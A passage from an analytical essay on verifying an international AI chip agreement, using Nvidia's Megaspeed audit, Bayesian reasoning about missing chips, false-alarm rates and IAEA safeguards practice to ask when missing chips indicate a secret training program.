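Operating a real data center is better cover but more expensive. Grunewald and Fist assume that a cloud company working as a front would have to keep as many as half of its chips, since a data center with hardly any customers, little power use and no maintenance requests would attract attention. Inspectors could look for the same signs.

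### Repair, scrap and typing errors

Ordinary losses matter because inspectors need to know how many missing chips to expect in a country where nobody is cheating. The rates in the following examples are assumptions, chosen only to show how large these losses could be.

If a country has a million chips, a tenth of them break each year, and each broken chip spends 30 days at a repair center, about 8,200 are away at any moment. That is slightly more than the 7,900 needed for the year-long training run. If the register had no entry for repairs, all 8,200 would appear to be missing. Inspectors could check a sample at the repair center, but because a broken chip can't authenticate itself, they would have to rely on its markings and the repair records.

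A manufacturer may also replace a faulty chip instead of returning it. The data center then has the right number of chips, but its list includes the faulty chip and not the replacement. The faulty chip needs its own entry at the repair center, because a technician might get it working again, and if the owner has already struck it off, nobody will be looking for it.

Scrapping can make the register overstate or understate the number of working chips. If the chips last five years on average, the country scraps about 200,000 a year. If owners forgot to report one in fifty of these, inspectors would find 4,000 chips missing that no longer exist. If owners reported them all, but one in fifty still worked and was sold by a recycler, the register would match the count exactly while 4,000 working chips were in unknown hands. A thief would much prefer this second method because it leaves no discrepancy.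 In either case, the government would probably not know what had happened, because it would have only the owners' word and perhaps a recycler's certificate. Certified destruction, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would deal with both problems.

Clerical errors are usually small, and many can be traced. If a clerk mistypes a serial number, the inspector finds one missing chip and one unlisted chip with nearly the same number in the same rack. Entering a delivery twice adds nonexistent chips to the register, but the duplicate serial numbers reveal the mistake. Errors in quantity are more troublesome if the register counts equipment without listing serial numbers. A clerk who records one 72-chip rack too many creates an apparent shortfall of 72 chips, more than four times the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues set for an unmonitored cluster.

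### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has better records of its chip sales than any government does, and for years it denied there was a problem. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) contrasts that remark with his testimony to two House committees on December 1, 2026. He said under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them.

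Huang had begun the day with a narrower defense in his prepared statement, which said Nvidia had complied with export law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*). By the evening, the committee's Republican majority and its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, agreed that he had changed his position on diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) adds that Huang did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on its Blackwell chips.

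Jensen Huang's admission to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 was his first in public, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He still maintained that Nvidia follows the rules, and said it cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also promised stronger safeguards.

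The claim about the supply chain is plausible. Nvidia typically sells its chips to companies that build them into servers, and several distributors may handle a server before it reaches a data center. But the law gives exporters little reason to find out more. Grunewald and Fist point out that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for willful violations, so a company that checks as little as possible is safer from prosecution than one that discovers a problem and sells anyway. Nvidia has responded to such criticism by saying that illicit trade would burden its business. Even if that is true, its 2025 statement that it had no evidence of diversion was little help in estimating how many chips were missing, because it had not tried to locate most of its chips. Late that year, at the US government's request, it tried to find the chips of one large customer, Megaspeed.

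## Nvidia's audit of the chips sold to Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road split off its overseas business in Singapore. In less than three years it became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. In late 2025 Nvidia looked for the chips Megaspeed had bought and could not find more than a third of them. Nvidia later said nearly all the rest were in warehouses, but did not say how many it had found there.

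### The account

Nuclear inspectors would set out Megaspeed's account, from its founding to November 2025, roughly like this:

| Entry | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | Assumption: a new company |
| Arrivals | 136,000 or more | Customs records |
| Departures | 0 | Assumption |
| Book inventory | 136,000 | Sum of the above |
| Physical inventory | 86,000 | Nvidia's audit |
| Unaccounted chips | 50,000 (37%) | Difference |

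The figure for arrivals comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that the firm Big Trade Data compiled. The hardware in those records was worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. The number that Nvidia found comes from Grunewald. If Megaspeed had legally sold some servers or sent some away for repair, those chips would count as departures and the gap would be smaller.

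The number of chips that arrived is also uncertain. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) used a different trade database and found that nearly $2 billion worth of restricted Nvidia technology went to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, between June 2024 and June 2025. Bloomberg's total covers a longer period and a second country, which may explain the difference, but nobody has publicly reconciled the two figures.

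Timing could explain part of the gap. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If Nvidia finished counting before these chips arrived, they were never missing, and the gap falls to about 32,500 chips, or 27 percent.

The missing chips were probably among Nvidia's newest. Cryptopolitan reports that more than half of the imports were from the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centers. The figures fit much better if "more than half" refers to the value of the imports than if it refers to the number of chips. Half of $4.6 billion would buy about 51,000 Blackwell chips at the November price of roughly $45,000 each, leaving about 85,000 older chips, close to the number Nvidia found. If more than half of the chips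 were Blackwells, Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older ones, and Nvidia could hardly have found 86,000 chips in total.

If so, nearly all of the 50,000 missing chips were Blackwells, which are about two and a half times as fast as an H100. They would equal about 125,000 H100s, more than four times the 29,000 in the training example.

### What Nvidia said it found

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the products sent to Megaspeed. It would not say whether the chips in the warehouses matched the number missing. Grunewald reports that Jensen Huang has since said Nvidia "counted every one".

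"Substantially all" is a weaker claim than "every one", because it could still be true if a thousand or two of the 136,000 chips were missing. An outsider can't check either claim without a total for the warehouses.

The warehouse explanation is plausible. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a new American permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. A company that buys chips that quickly may have nowhere to install them. An American official who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024 had already found Nvidia hardware still in boxes, according to The New York Times. But officials also worried about the boxes, since hardware in storage is easy to ship elsewhere after an inspection.

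Some of the 86,000 are in doubt as well. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told reporters they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this, Stanciuc reports. The operators may have been mistaken, or the servers may have been moved before reporters asked. But if Nvidia's count included chips at those two sites, the count needs checking too.

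The count is also out of date. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres, which ran by far the largest Megaspeed site, had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company by February 2026. The new tenant took over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed, enough to run about 57,000 H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each. Nvidia had seen a vast quantity of servers at Bridge's facilities the previous fall, and it is unclear where they went.

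### Contracts worth $13.3 billion

On December 1, 2026, Reuters reported that Megaspeed's internal documents listed $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed Made $13 Billion Worth of Deals With Nvidia for AI-Related Hardware* (2026). That is $8.7 billion more than the recorded imports. The difference would buy about 257,000 chips at the average import value of about $34,000 each, but this is not a count of missing chips.

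Some contracts may never have led to a delivery that customs could record, since Megaspeed's purchases stalled in mid-2025, when Morgan Stanley was projecting up to $3.2 billion of further orders over the next year. Contracts can also include networking equipment, installation and support. If the documents record both the purchase of a server and its later lease to a customer, the total counts that server twice. The customs figure is a minimum from two countries, and Megaspeed also has an affiliate in Thailand.

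An inspector could still use the contracts by asking for a delivery note or a cancellation for each one. If a contract had a delivery note but no matching customs record, the inspector would have found chips not counted in the 136,000.

### Investigations, blacklisting and testimony

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments published a short chronology, which TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement* summarizes. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents, working with the authorities in Singapore, checked Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over and is leading a criminal investigation.

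Reports differ on the reason for the handover. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that links the halt to an intervention by Nvidia's lawyer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. Both accounts can be true, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyer caused the pause. As of November 11, 2026, EconoTimes knew of no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed.

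On November 23 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters now need a license to send them anything covered by American export rules, and officials will deny applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The department did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred.

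Huang testified twice the following week. In his opening statement to two House committees on December 1, he said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge", a weaker statement than his earlier claim to have counted every one. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in the interview.

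On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off in June 2025 after the company resisted inspections of its equipment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Nvidia had given other accounts before:

- In October 2025 it said that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, and gave no reason.
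- In November 2025 it said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the answer was no.
- In the summer of 2026 its general counsel told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about one of its executives.

The ban is also hard to reconcile with the 17,544 chips that reached Malaysia five months after it began. An Nvidia spokesman said that Commerce had since allowed the company to send parts and replacement components, but that would not cover $787 million worth of new chips. A server maker may have delivered hardware that it already owned. In that case, Nvidia's ban did not control what its partners shipped, and Nvidia's sales records would not show when Megaspeed received the chips.

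Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports the company's account. This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang, since a company can let in government agents and still turn away a supplier.

### Who kept the books

Nobody outside Megaspeed had an itemized ledger of its chips like the one inspectors use at a nuclear plant. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* notes that individual chips are much harder to trace once they are inside servers. Most of Megaspeed's chips came from Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, so Nvidia's ledger would list many of them as sales to a server maker.

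This left journalists to build the book inventory from customs entries. The New York Times published one from June 2024, for $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China. It lists the server model, route, sender and recipient, but no serial numbers. The recipient's registered address was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. A register based on such entries would list a location that had probably never held any chips.

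The entries also don't show who owned the chips. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and has not explained how it paid for billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Grunewald cites a report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. An inspector would also have wanted to see the loan agreements, because a lender that can seize the business may end up controlling the chips.

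### Who counted

Nvidia counted the chips itself and had a stake in the result. Proof of smuggling would have lost Nvidia a large customer and exposed its past sales to investigation. In October 2025, when customs records already showed billions of dollars in imports, Nvidia described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud". In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the audit committee of Nvidia's board had commissioned any independent evaluation of the company's export compliance, for example by outside auditors.

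Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He resigned in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). American officials suspect the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. This is a strong reason not to accept his word in place of a list, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

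A seller has some advantages as an inspector. Nvidia's staff can recognize a fake server, and Nvidia could threaten to withhold future deliveries if a customer refused to let them in. That threat worked only while Megaspeed hoped to buy more chips, and Nvidia has little left to withhold now that Megaspeed is on the Entity List.

### What an independent inspector would have required

In its statements about the visits, Nvidia doesn't mention matching serial numbers. The visits were spread over several months, and Nvidia checked some of the warehouses after the data centers. Without seals or cameras, a server that its staff counted in a data center in October could have been moved to a warehouse and counted again in December.

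An independent inspector would have asked Megaspeed for a list of every chip, with its serial number and location on a fixed date, and compared that list with the server makers' sales records. Teams would then have visited all the data centers and warehouses on the same day. They would have switched on some of the servers, opened some of the crates and sealed the rest. For each chip that had left, Megaspeed would have had to show where it went.

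With 37 percent of the chips missing, an inspector who asked to see just ten, chosen at random from the purchase records, would have had a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that Megaspeed could not produce. Nvidia's later claim would be almost as easy to test. If an inspector asked for 300 random chips and saw all of them, it would be very unlikely that more than about 1,360 of the 136,000 were missing.

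Inspectors would also have looked for places that Megaspeed had not listed. In a 2024 investor presentation, the company wrote that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner was in "a specific area", which it didn't name. Cryptopolitan adds that a Chinese company with the same branding had advertised jobs near a Shanghai site, for work on restricted Nvidia chips. Inspectors could have visited that site, though the advertisements don't prove that any of the missing chips were there.

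On November 12, 2026, CNA reported that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export rules. The lawyers can presumably see purchase and shipping records that Nvidia never had. But Megaspeed is paying them, and a total without serial numbers would be no easier to check than Nvidia's total.

Because of the delay of about a year, the census also can't show where a chip was in 2025. A chip is no longer missing once the lawyers find it and match its serial number to a purchase record, wherever it was then. If they can't find a chip, Megaspeed may have lost it before Nvidia's audit or sold it after leaving its largest site.

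### Different conclusions from the same gap

By the end of 2026 the parties had drawn very different conclusions:

| Party | Conclusion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No evidence of diversion | A total for the warehouses |
| Megaspeed | It obeyed every export law | A list that outsiders can check |
| Commerce Department | A significant risk of diversion | A finding that diversion occurred |
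| Malaysia's trade ministry (December 2025) | No clear evidence of violations | A public count of its own |
| Grunewald | Megaspeed may have smuggled about 50,000 chips | Direct evidence that they reached China |

Nvidia and the Commerce Department differ mainly in how they treat a chip that nobody can locate. Nvidia assumed that such chips were legitimate unless somebody showed they had gone to China. Commerce needed only a serious risk to blacklist Megaspeed, though prosecutors would need much more to convict anyone. Megaspeed's rental of chips to Chinese customers is well documented, but Grunewald calls the evidence for smuggling thinner.

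He also cites a report by The Information that the same former executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed ever bought, so the shipments can't yet explain its missing 50,000.

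## When missing chips are evidence of a secret program

Suppose inspectors count a country's AI chips and find several thousand missing. How much this should worry the other parties depends mainly on how often countries without a secret program have just as many chips missing.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates a probability based on new evidence. It requires the probability before anyone saw the evidence, called the prior, and how often the evidence would appear if the suspicion were true and if it were false. Nobody has measured any of these for missing chips, so the values here are illustrations.

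Suppose that 1,000 countries are in the suspect's position and that 5 percent of them, or 50, have a secret program. If 80 percent of secret programs leave a gap of this size, 40 of those 50 countries have a gap. If smuggling and errors leave a similar gap in 40 percent of the 950 countries without a program, another 380 have a gap. The chance that the suspect has a program is therefore 40 in 420, or about 10 percent. The gap has nearly doubled the probability, but the suspect still very likely has no program.

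Now suppose honest countries keep accurate records, so only 2 percent of them, or 19, have such a gap. The chance that a country with the gap has a secret program is then 40 in 59, or about 68 percent, although the number of missing chips is the same.

As a formula, the first calculation is:

P(program | gap) = (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

The vertical bar means "given". The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. A gap that is twice as likely with a program as without one (80 percent versus 40 percent) changes the odds to 2 to 19. A gap that is 40 times as likely (80 percent versus 2 percent) changes them to 40 to 19.

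The result also depends on the prior:

| Prior chance of a program | 40% of honest countries have such a gap | 10% have one | 2% have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 68% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 91% |

Two governments can therefore disagree about the same gap without either making a mistake. If honest countries rarely have gaps, a government that initially saw a 1 percent chance of a secret program would still think there probably wasn't one, while a government that initially saw a 20 percent chance would be nearly certain there was. Counting chips can't settle that disagreement, because the initial estimates come from intelligence reports and past behavior.

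Better counting alone would help little. In the first example, if all secret programs left a gap, rather than 80 percent of them, the chance that a gap reflects a secret program would rise only from 10 percent to 12 percent. Reducing smuggling and bookkeeping errors would help far more.

### When the books balance

With the first set of numbers, 10 of the 50 countries with a program and 570 of the 950 honest ones would have no gap. Finding no gap would therefore lower the estimated chance that a country has a program from 5 percent to just under 2 percent.

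That reassurance depends on most secret programs taking chips from the declared stock. A government that left chips out of its baseline declaration wouldn't need to take any from that stock. Suppose only 10 percent of secret programs would leave a gap, because the others run on chips that nobody declared. Even if honest countries kept accurate records, a balanced account would then lower the estimated chance of a secret program only from 5 percent to 4.6 percent.

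If honest countries often had gaps in their chip accounts, a balanced account would slightly raise the chance of a secret program, to about 7 percent, because a government with a hidden stock would have tidier official books than most honest countries.

### False alarms at many sites

An inspectorate would check many sites, and some honest ones would fail. Suppose an alarm goes off when a site's missing chips exceed a set tolerance, and ordinary losses push 5 percent of honest sites over it each year. Among 100 honest sites, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, and the average number of false alarms is five.

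With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per site, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 63 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the inspectors would need a rate of about 0.05 percent per site. They would then have to tolerate discrepancies so large that they would miss many real thefts. These figures assume that the sites' errors are unrelated. If many sites used the same faulty inventory software, the inspectors could get no alarms in most years and dozens in another.

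If there were also one guilty site, with an 80 percent chance of setting off its alarm, an average year would bring five false alarms and 0.8 true ones. Any given alarm would then have a 14 percent chance of coming from the guilty site. A politician who announced an alarm without mentioning the other 100 sites would make it sound much more damning than it is.

A closer check can help separate real alarms from false ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests investigating whichever site or organization is in doubt more intensively than would be practical everywhere. If a recount cleared nine out of ten honest sites and never cleared the guilty one, an alarm that remained after the recount would have a 62 percent chance of being real. But the recount has to be independent of the first count. If both rely on a register that lists a delivery twice,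 the recount will repeat the error.

The parties should also fix the tolerance before the count. According to the IAEA, nuclear inspectors choose their false-alarm rate before they run the test. A government that could choose the tolerance afterwards could make almost any gap look alarming or harmless.

### Smuggling as an excuse and as a pretext

A government that plans to cheat benefits from a smuggling market. Nuclear inspectors call a similar method "diversion into MUF". As the IAEA describes it, a thief removes material without falsifying the records and lets it appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), assuming the usual uncertainty is large enough to hide the loss. A government could likewise move 5,000 chips to a secret data center and report them stolen, which would be believable if smugglers were in fact taking thousands of chips a year. In the example, the other parties' suspicion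 falls from 68 percent to 10 percent when ordinary gaps are frequent, so a cheating government has a good reason to leave smugglers alone.

A secret program could also buy its chips from smugglers. If a ministry buys through gray-market brokers, investigators who establish that smugglers took the chips have found out how the chips left, but not who is using them. The program might even be in a different country from the one missing the chips. A shortfall in Malaysia's records could be evidence of a secret data center in China or the United States, and Malaysia's government might know nothing about it.

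Officials who want a confrontation or want to leave the agreement can use the same uncertainty, as some did with Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from the debate over banning nuclear tests. A state could muffle a test's seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, then insist that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable.

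Opponents of a chip agreement could likewise assume that all the missing chips work, that they are in one building, and that skilled researchers are using them with the best algorithms available. Each assumption might be reasonable, but all three are much less likely to be true together than any one is alone.

Mistaking missing chips for evidence of a secret program could lead to an attack. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let a party that had credible evidence of forbidden AI development take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. To prevent abuse, states would have to try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies, and state publicly what they were targeting and when they would stop. They could not use the threat as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. An Executive Council would review each action,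 but at first its only members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would require consensus, so either could probably block a ruling against itself.

### Whether a gap is a breach

The parties could agree to treat any unexplained gap above the tolerance as a violation, whatever its cause. The burden of explaining the gap would then fall on the party's own government, which controls the police, customs and tax records and can find out far more than foreign inspectors. That government would also have a strong reason to pursue smugglers. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent, just as nuclear inspectors don't when material disappears for unknown purposes. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly does this already, because it requires each party's 90-day register to be "updated and accurate". A party whose register lists chips that nobody can find has arguably broken that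 rule.

But a strict rule could punish countries for weak policing and discourage honesty. An official who discovers that 3,000 chips are missing would be tempted to forge destruction certificates instead of reporting the loss. The register would then balance, and inspectors would lose the evidence that a gap provides.

The alternative is to investigate a gap but impose no penalty until there is evidence of cheating. This makes sense if nine out of ten gaps are innocent. Owners would have less to fear from reporting a loss early, when investigators have the best chance of tracing the chips.

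A cheater could exploit this leniency by answering slowly. A state with 29,000 missing H100s, for example, could prolong its correspondence with inspectors for the 100 days it needed to finish its training run. It could also create several smaller gaps, each with a plausible excuse. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty for an ambiguous violation, or imposing the full penalty only some of the time, so that a state that commits a series of them can expect a heavy penalty overall.

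The best solution is probably to separate the duty to account for chips from the ban on secret training. A government that can't explain a gap would breach the duty to account and face modest, automatic consequences. An accusation of secret training would require more evidence. Baker and colleagues similarly write that the parties could define a state's refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and could also presume that it indicates a substantive one.

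How strongly to respond depends on the cost of being wrong. If *p* is the chance of a program, a response is worthwhile when

*p* × (harm prevented if there is a program) > (1 − *p*) × (harm done if there isn't)

If there is a 10 percent chance that the missing chips are in a secret program, a response is justified only if the harm it would prevent is more than nine times the harm it would do to an innocent country. An extra inspection easily meets this test because it would inconvenience an innocent country for only a few days. A military strike meets it only if the program would be many times worse than bombing an innocent country and the strike would stop the program.

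The formula compares striking now with doing nothing. If an inspection could show whether a program exists before a training run finished, an immediate strike would prevent much less harm. So even people who think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, as Scher and colleagues do, need not conclude that a small chance of a program justifies a strike.

### Evidence that separates the causes

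Investigators can narrow down the cause by looking at which chips are missing and what else has changed:

| Clue | Errors and scrap | Commercial smuggling | Secret program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips went missing | Many sites, roughly in proportion to their stock | A few buyers or brokers | A few sites, unless the government scatters the losses |
| Type | Often old or mixed | Models with a high resale price | Many matching chips |
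| Networking gear | Mostly still on site | Gone if smugglers took whole systems | Gone, or bought separately |
| Electricity | No new demand | Demand spread among many buyers | New demand at one or a few sites |
| Where chips resurface | Storerooms and recyclers | Dealers and commercial data centers | Rarely anywhere |

Suppose 1,000 chips are missing from 100 data centers of equal size. If each chip had gone missing independently, almost all the centers would have lost between 4 and 16. A center that had lost 300 would need a separate explanation. This test is good at distinguishing accidents from organized removal, but poor at distinguishing a smuggler from a government, since both would prefer to take many chips at once. A careful government might also take ten chips from each site to make the losses look accidental.

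The type of chip missing is also weak evidence of a secret program. If most of the missing chips are new, clerical errors and unrecorded recycling are less likely explanations, because they affect old chips too. But smugglers also want new chips, so the chips could have been smuggled for other uses.

Networking equipment is more informative. A developer has to connect thousands of chips with fast switches and cables to train a large model, but someone who sells servers one at a time doesn't. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires registers to list the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves, so inspectors could check whether networking equipment had disappeared from the same site as the chips. They could also ask manufacturers about unusual orders. Missing networking equipment can mislead inspectors when smugglers sell complete racks, because each rack includes its internal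 connections.

Investigators can also calculate how much electricity the missing chips would need, which is about 35 megawatts for 29,000 H100s. New demand of about that size at a site with no declared chips would be a good reason to inspect it. Finding no such demand would prove little, because small sites and stored chips are hard to detect this way. To find those, investigators would need help from people who know about them. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors at every cluster size the draft would regulate, down to 16 chips.

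The best evidence is a recovered chip whose serial number matches one recorded as missing. If police find one in an undeclared military building, the government has a lot to explain. If they find hundreds at dealers in several countries, smuggling is a much better explanation than a secret program. To find missing chips, Scher and colleagues propose running sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers, and watching repair shops, where the chips may turn up when they break.

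But recovered chips are not a random sample of the missing ones. Chips in a secret data center are not for sale, so all 200 chips that police recover could come from dealers while the other 4,800 are training a model. A government could even sell a few hundred chips as decoys.

Bayes' rule can combine the clues. In the 10 percent case, the odds of a secret program start at 2 to 19. If all the missing chips left one site in the same week, and this is three times as likely with a secret program as without one, the odds rise to 6 to 19, or 24 percent. If the switches are gone too, and that is also three times as likely with a program, the odds rise to 18 to 19, or 49 percent. If investigators instead trace nearly all the chips to ordinary foreign buyers, and this is 20 times as likely without a program, the original 10 percent falls to about half a percent.

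Multiplying in this way is valid only if the clues are independent. A single stolen shipment would naturally contain one type of chip, come from one site and include the switches, so counting these as three separate clues would make the case for a secret program look much stronger than it is.

### How the IAEA handles a discrepancy

The IAEA follows a formal sequence when nuclear material accounts don't match. It first records a discrepancy, which is an inconsistency within a plant's records or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. Most of the work at this stage is looking for an innocent explanation. If the agency finds none, it may conclude that declared material is missing.

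A large gap in the material balance counts as a possible *anomaly*, an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. Refusing access and tampering with cameras or seals are also possible anomalies, but an anomaly does not by itself prove that the state diverted material.

The state learns of the problem early, because the IAEA usually sends it the results within 60 days of an inspection, including any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. The agency also sends a separate statement of the amount of material unaccounted for, usually within 60 days after the end of the month in which inspectors verified the stock. The state must send the agency a special report if it loses more than a specified amount of material, so failing to report a large loss is itself a problem.

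If questions remain, the International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for more information or carry out a special inspection. Its head reports every year on how safeguards are working to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. The agency's technical staff establish the facts of a possible violation, but the board decides how to respond and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea.

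When the IAEA tells states about shipments that have no matching receipt, it leaves out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity (16 grams for plutonium). If the significant quantity for chips were 7,900 H100s, the same fraction would be about 16 chips.

### Consultative commissions

Two rival states can also settle doubts directly. From the 1970s, American and Soviet officials met in a standing commission to discuss compliance with their missile treaties. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study that describes such commissions as perhaps the most important form of cooperation in verification. According to the study, a commission should consist of highly qualified experts, exist to preserve the agreement, and deal promptly with ambiguities, misunderstandings and technical violations.

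A commission would let officials privately compare the serial numbers of a missing shipment before either government publicly accused the other. They could also agree on how to treat cases unforeseen in the treaty, such as a chip that a manufacturer replaced under warranty. But private talks can hide a problem from other countries, and each side can block a conclusion it dislikes.

A neutral inspectorate would suit an agreement with many members better than mutual inspection. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as political. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Multilateral treaties used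 inspectors from an institution in 47 percent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate.

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines the two models. A party with a concern would notify the other party and the agreement's leadership. The other party would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation wasn't good enough, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

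The inspection would be fast, but the council could order it only by consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one in America. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have historically not called for challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. A large enough gap in a chip register could be another trigger. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year would then need to change, since 500 honest sites with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 25 alarms.

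### Tolerances, deadlines and running totals

To set a tolerance, inspectors would need to know how many chips honest countries usually lose, which they could measure in a joint trial before the agreement took effect. If they watched 150 honest sites for a year and saw no large gap, they could be 95 percent confident that such gaps occur at fewer than 2 percent of honest sites a year. Daley recommends this kind of joint testing before governments fix their positions. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the nuclear test ban's verification system, and he thinks similar work for AI would have to go much faster.

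Suppose trials showed that a country with a million chips typically loses 1,000 a year. If the chips disappeared one at a time, independently, the yearly total would have a standard deviation of about 32. If they disappeared in racks of 72, the standard deviation would be about 270. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, the parties would then have to tolerate losses of up to about 1,440 chips a year. The country could lose nearly 900 chips on top of the usual 1,000 before the chance of an alarm reached 95 percent. Those 900 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than a year, so the parties would also have to reduce ordinary losses.

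Deadlines should depend on how fast the missing chips could do harm. At the training speed used earlier, the times are:

| Missing H100s | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 29,000 | 10 days | 100 days |

The IAEA's usual 60 days for reporting to a state would be too slow for a chip agreement. With 5,000 missing chips, a state could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations before it received the report. Inspectors should also count the time from the day they last saw the chips, not the day they noticed that some were missing. If the last count was 90 days ago, the state may already have finished such a run.

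The running total also needs a limit. In the example, a country that diverted 300 chips each year would avoid an alarm in about 70 percent of years. But over five years, its missing chips would total 1,500 more than the expected 5,000, and that total would exceed a five-year limit about 80 percent of the time.

Ordinary chip losses add up over the years instead of canceling out like random measurement errors. Even an honest country's total of missing chips keeps growing, so inspectors would have to compare it with the losses they expect by that point instead of a fixed number. If they overestimated ordinary losses by 200 chips a year, a state could hide 1,000 chips in five years.

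### Duties to police smugglers

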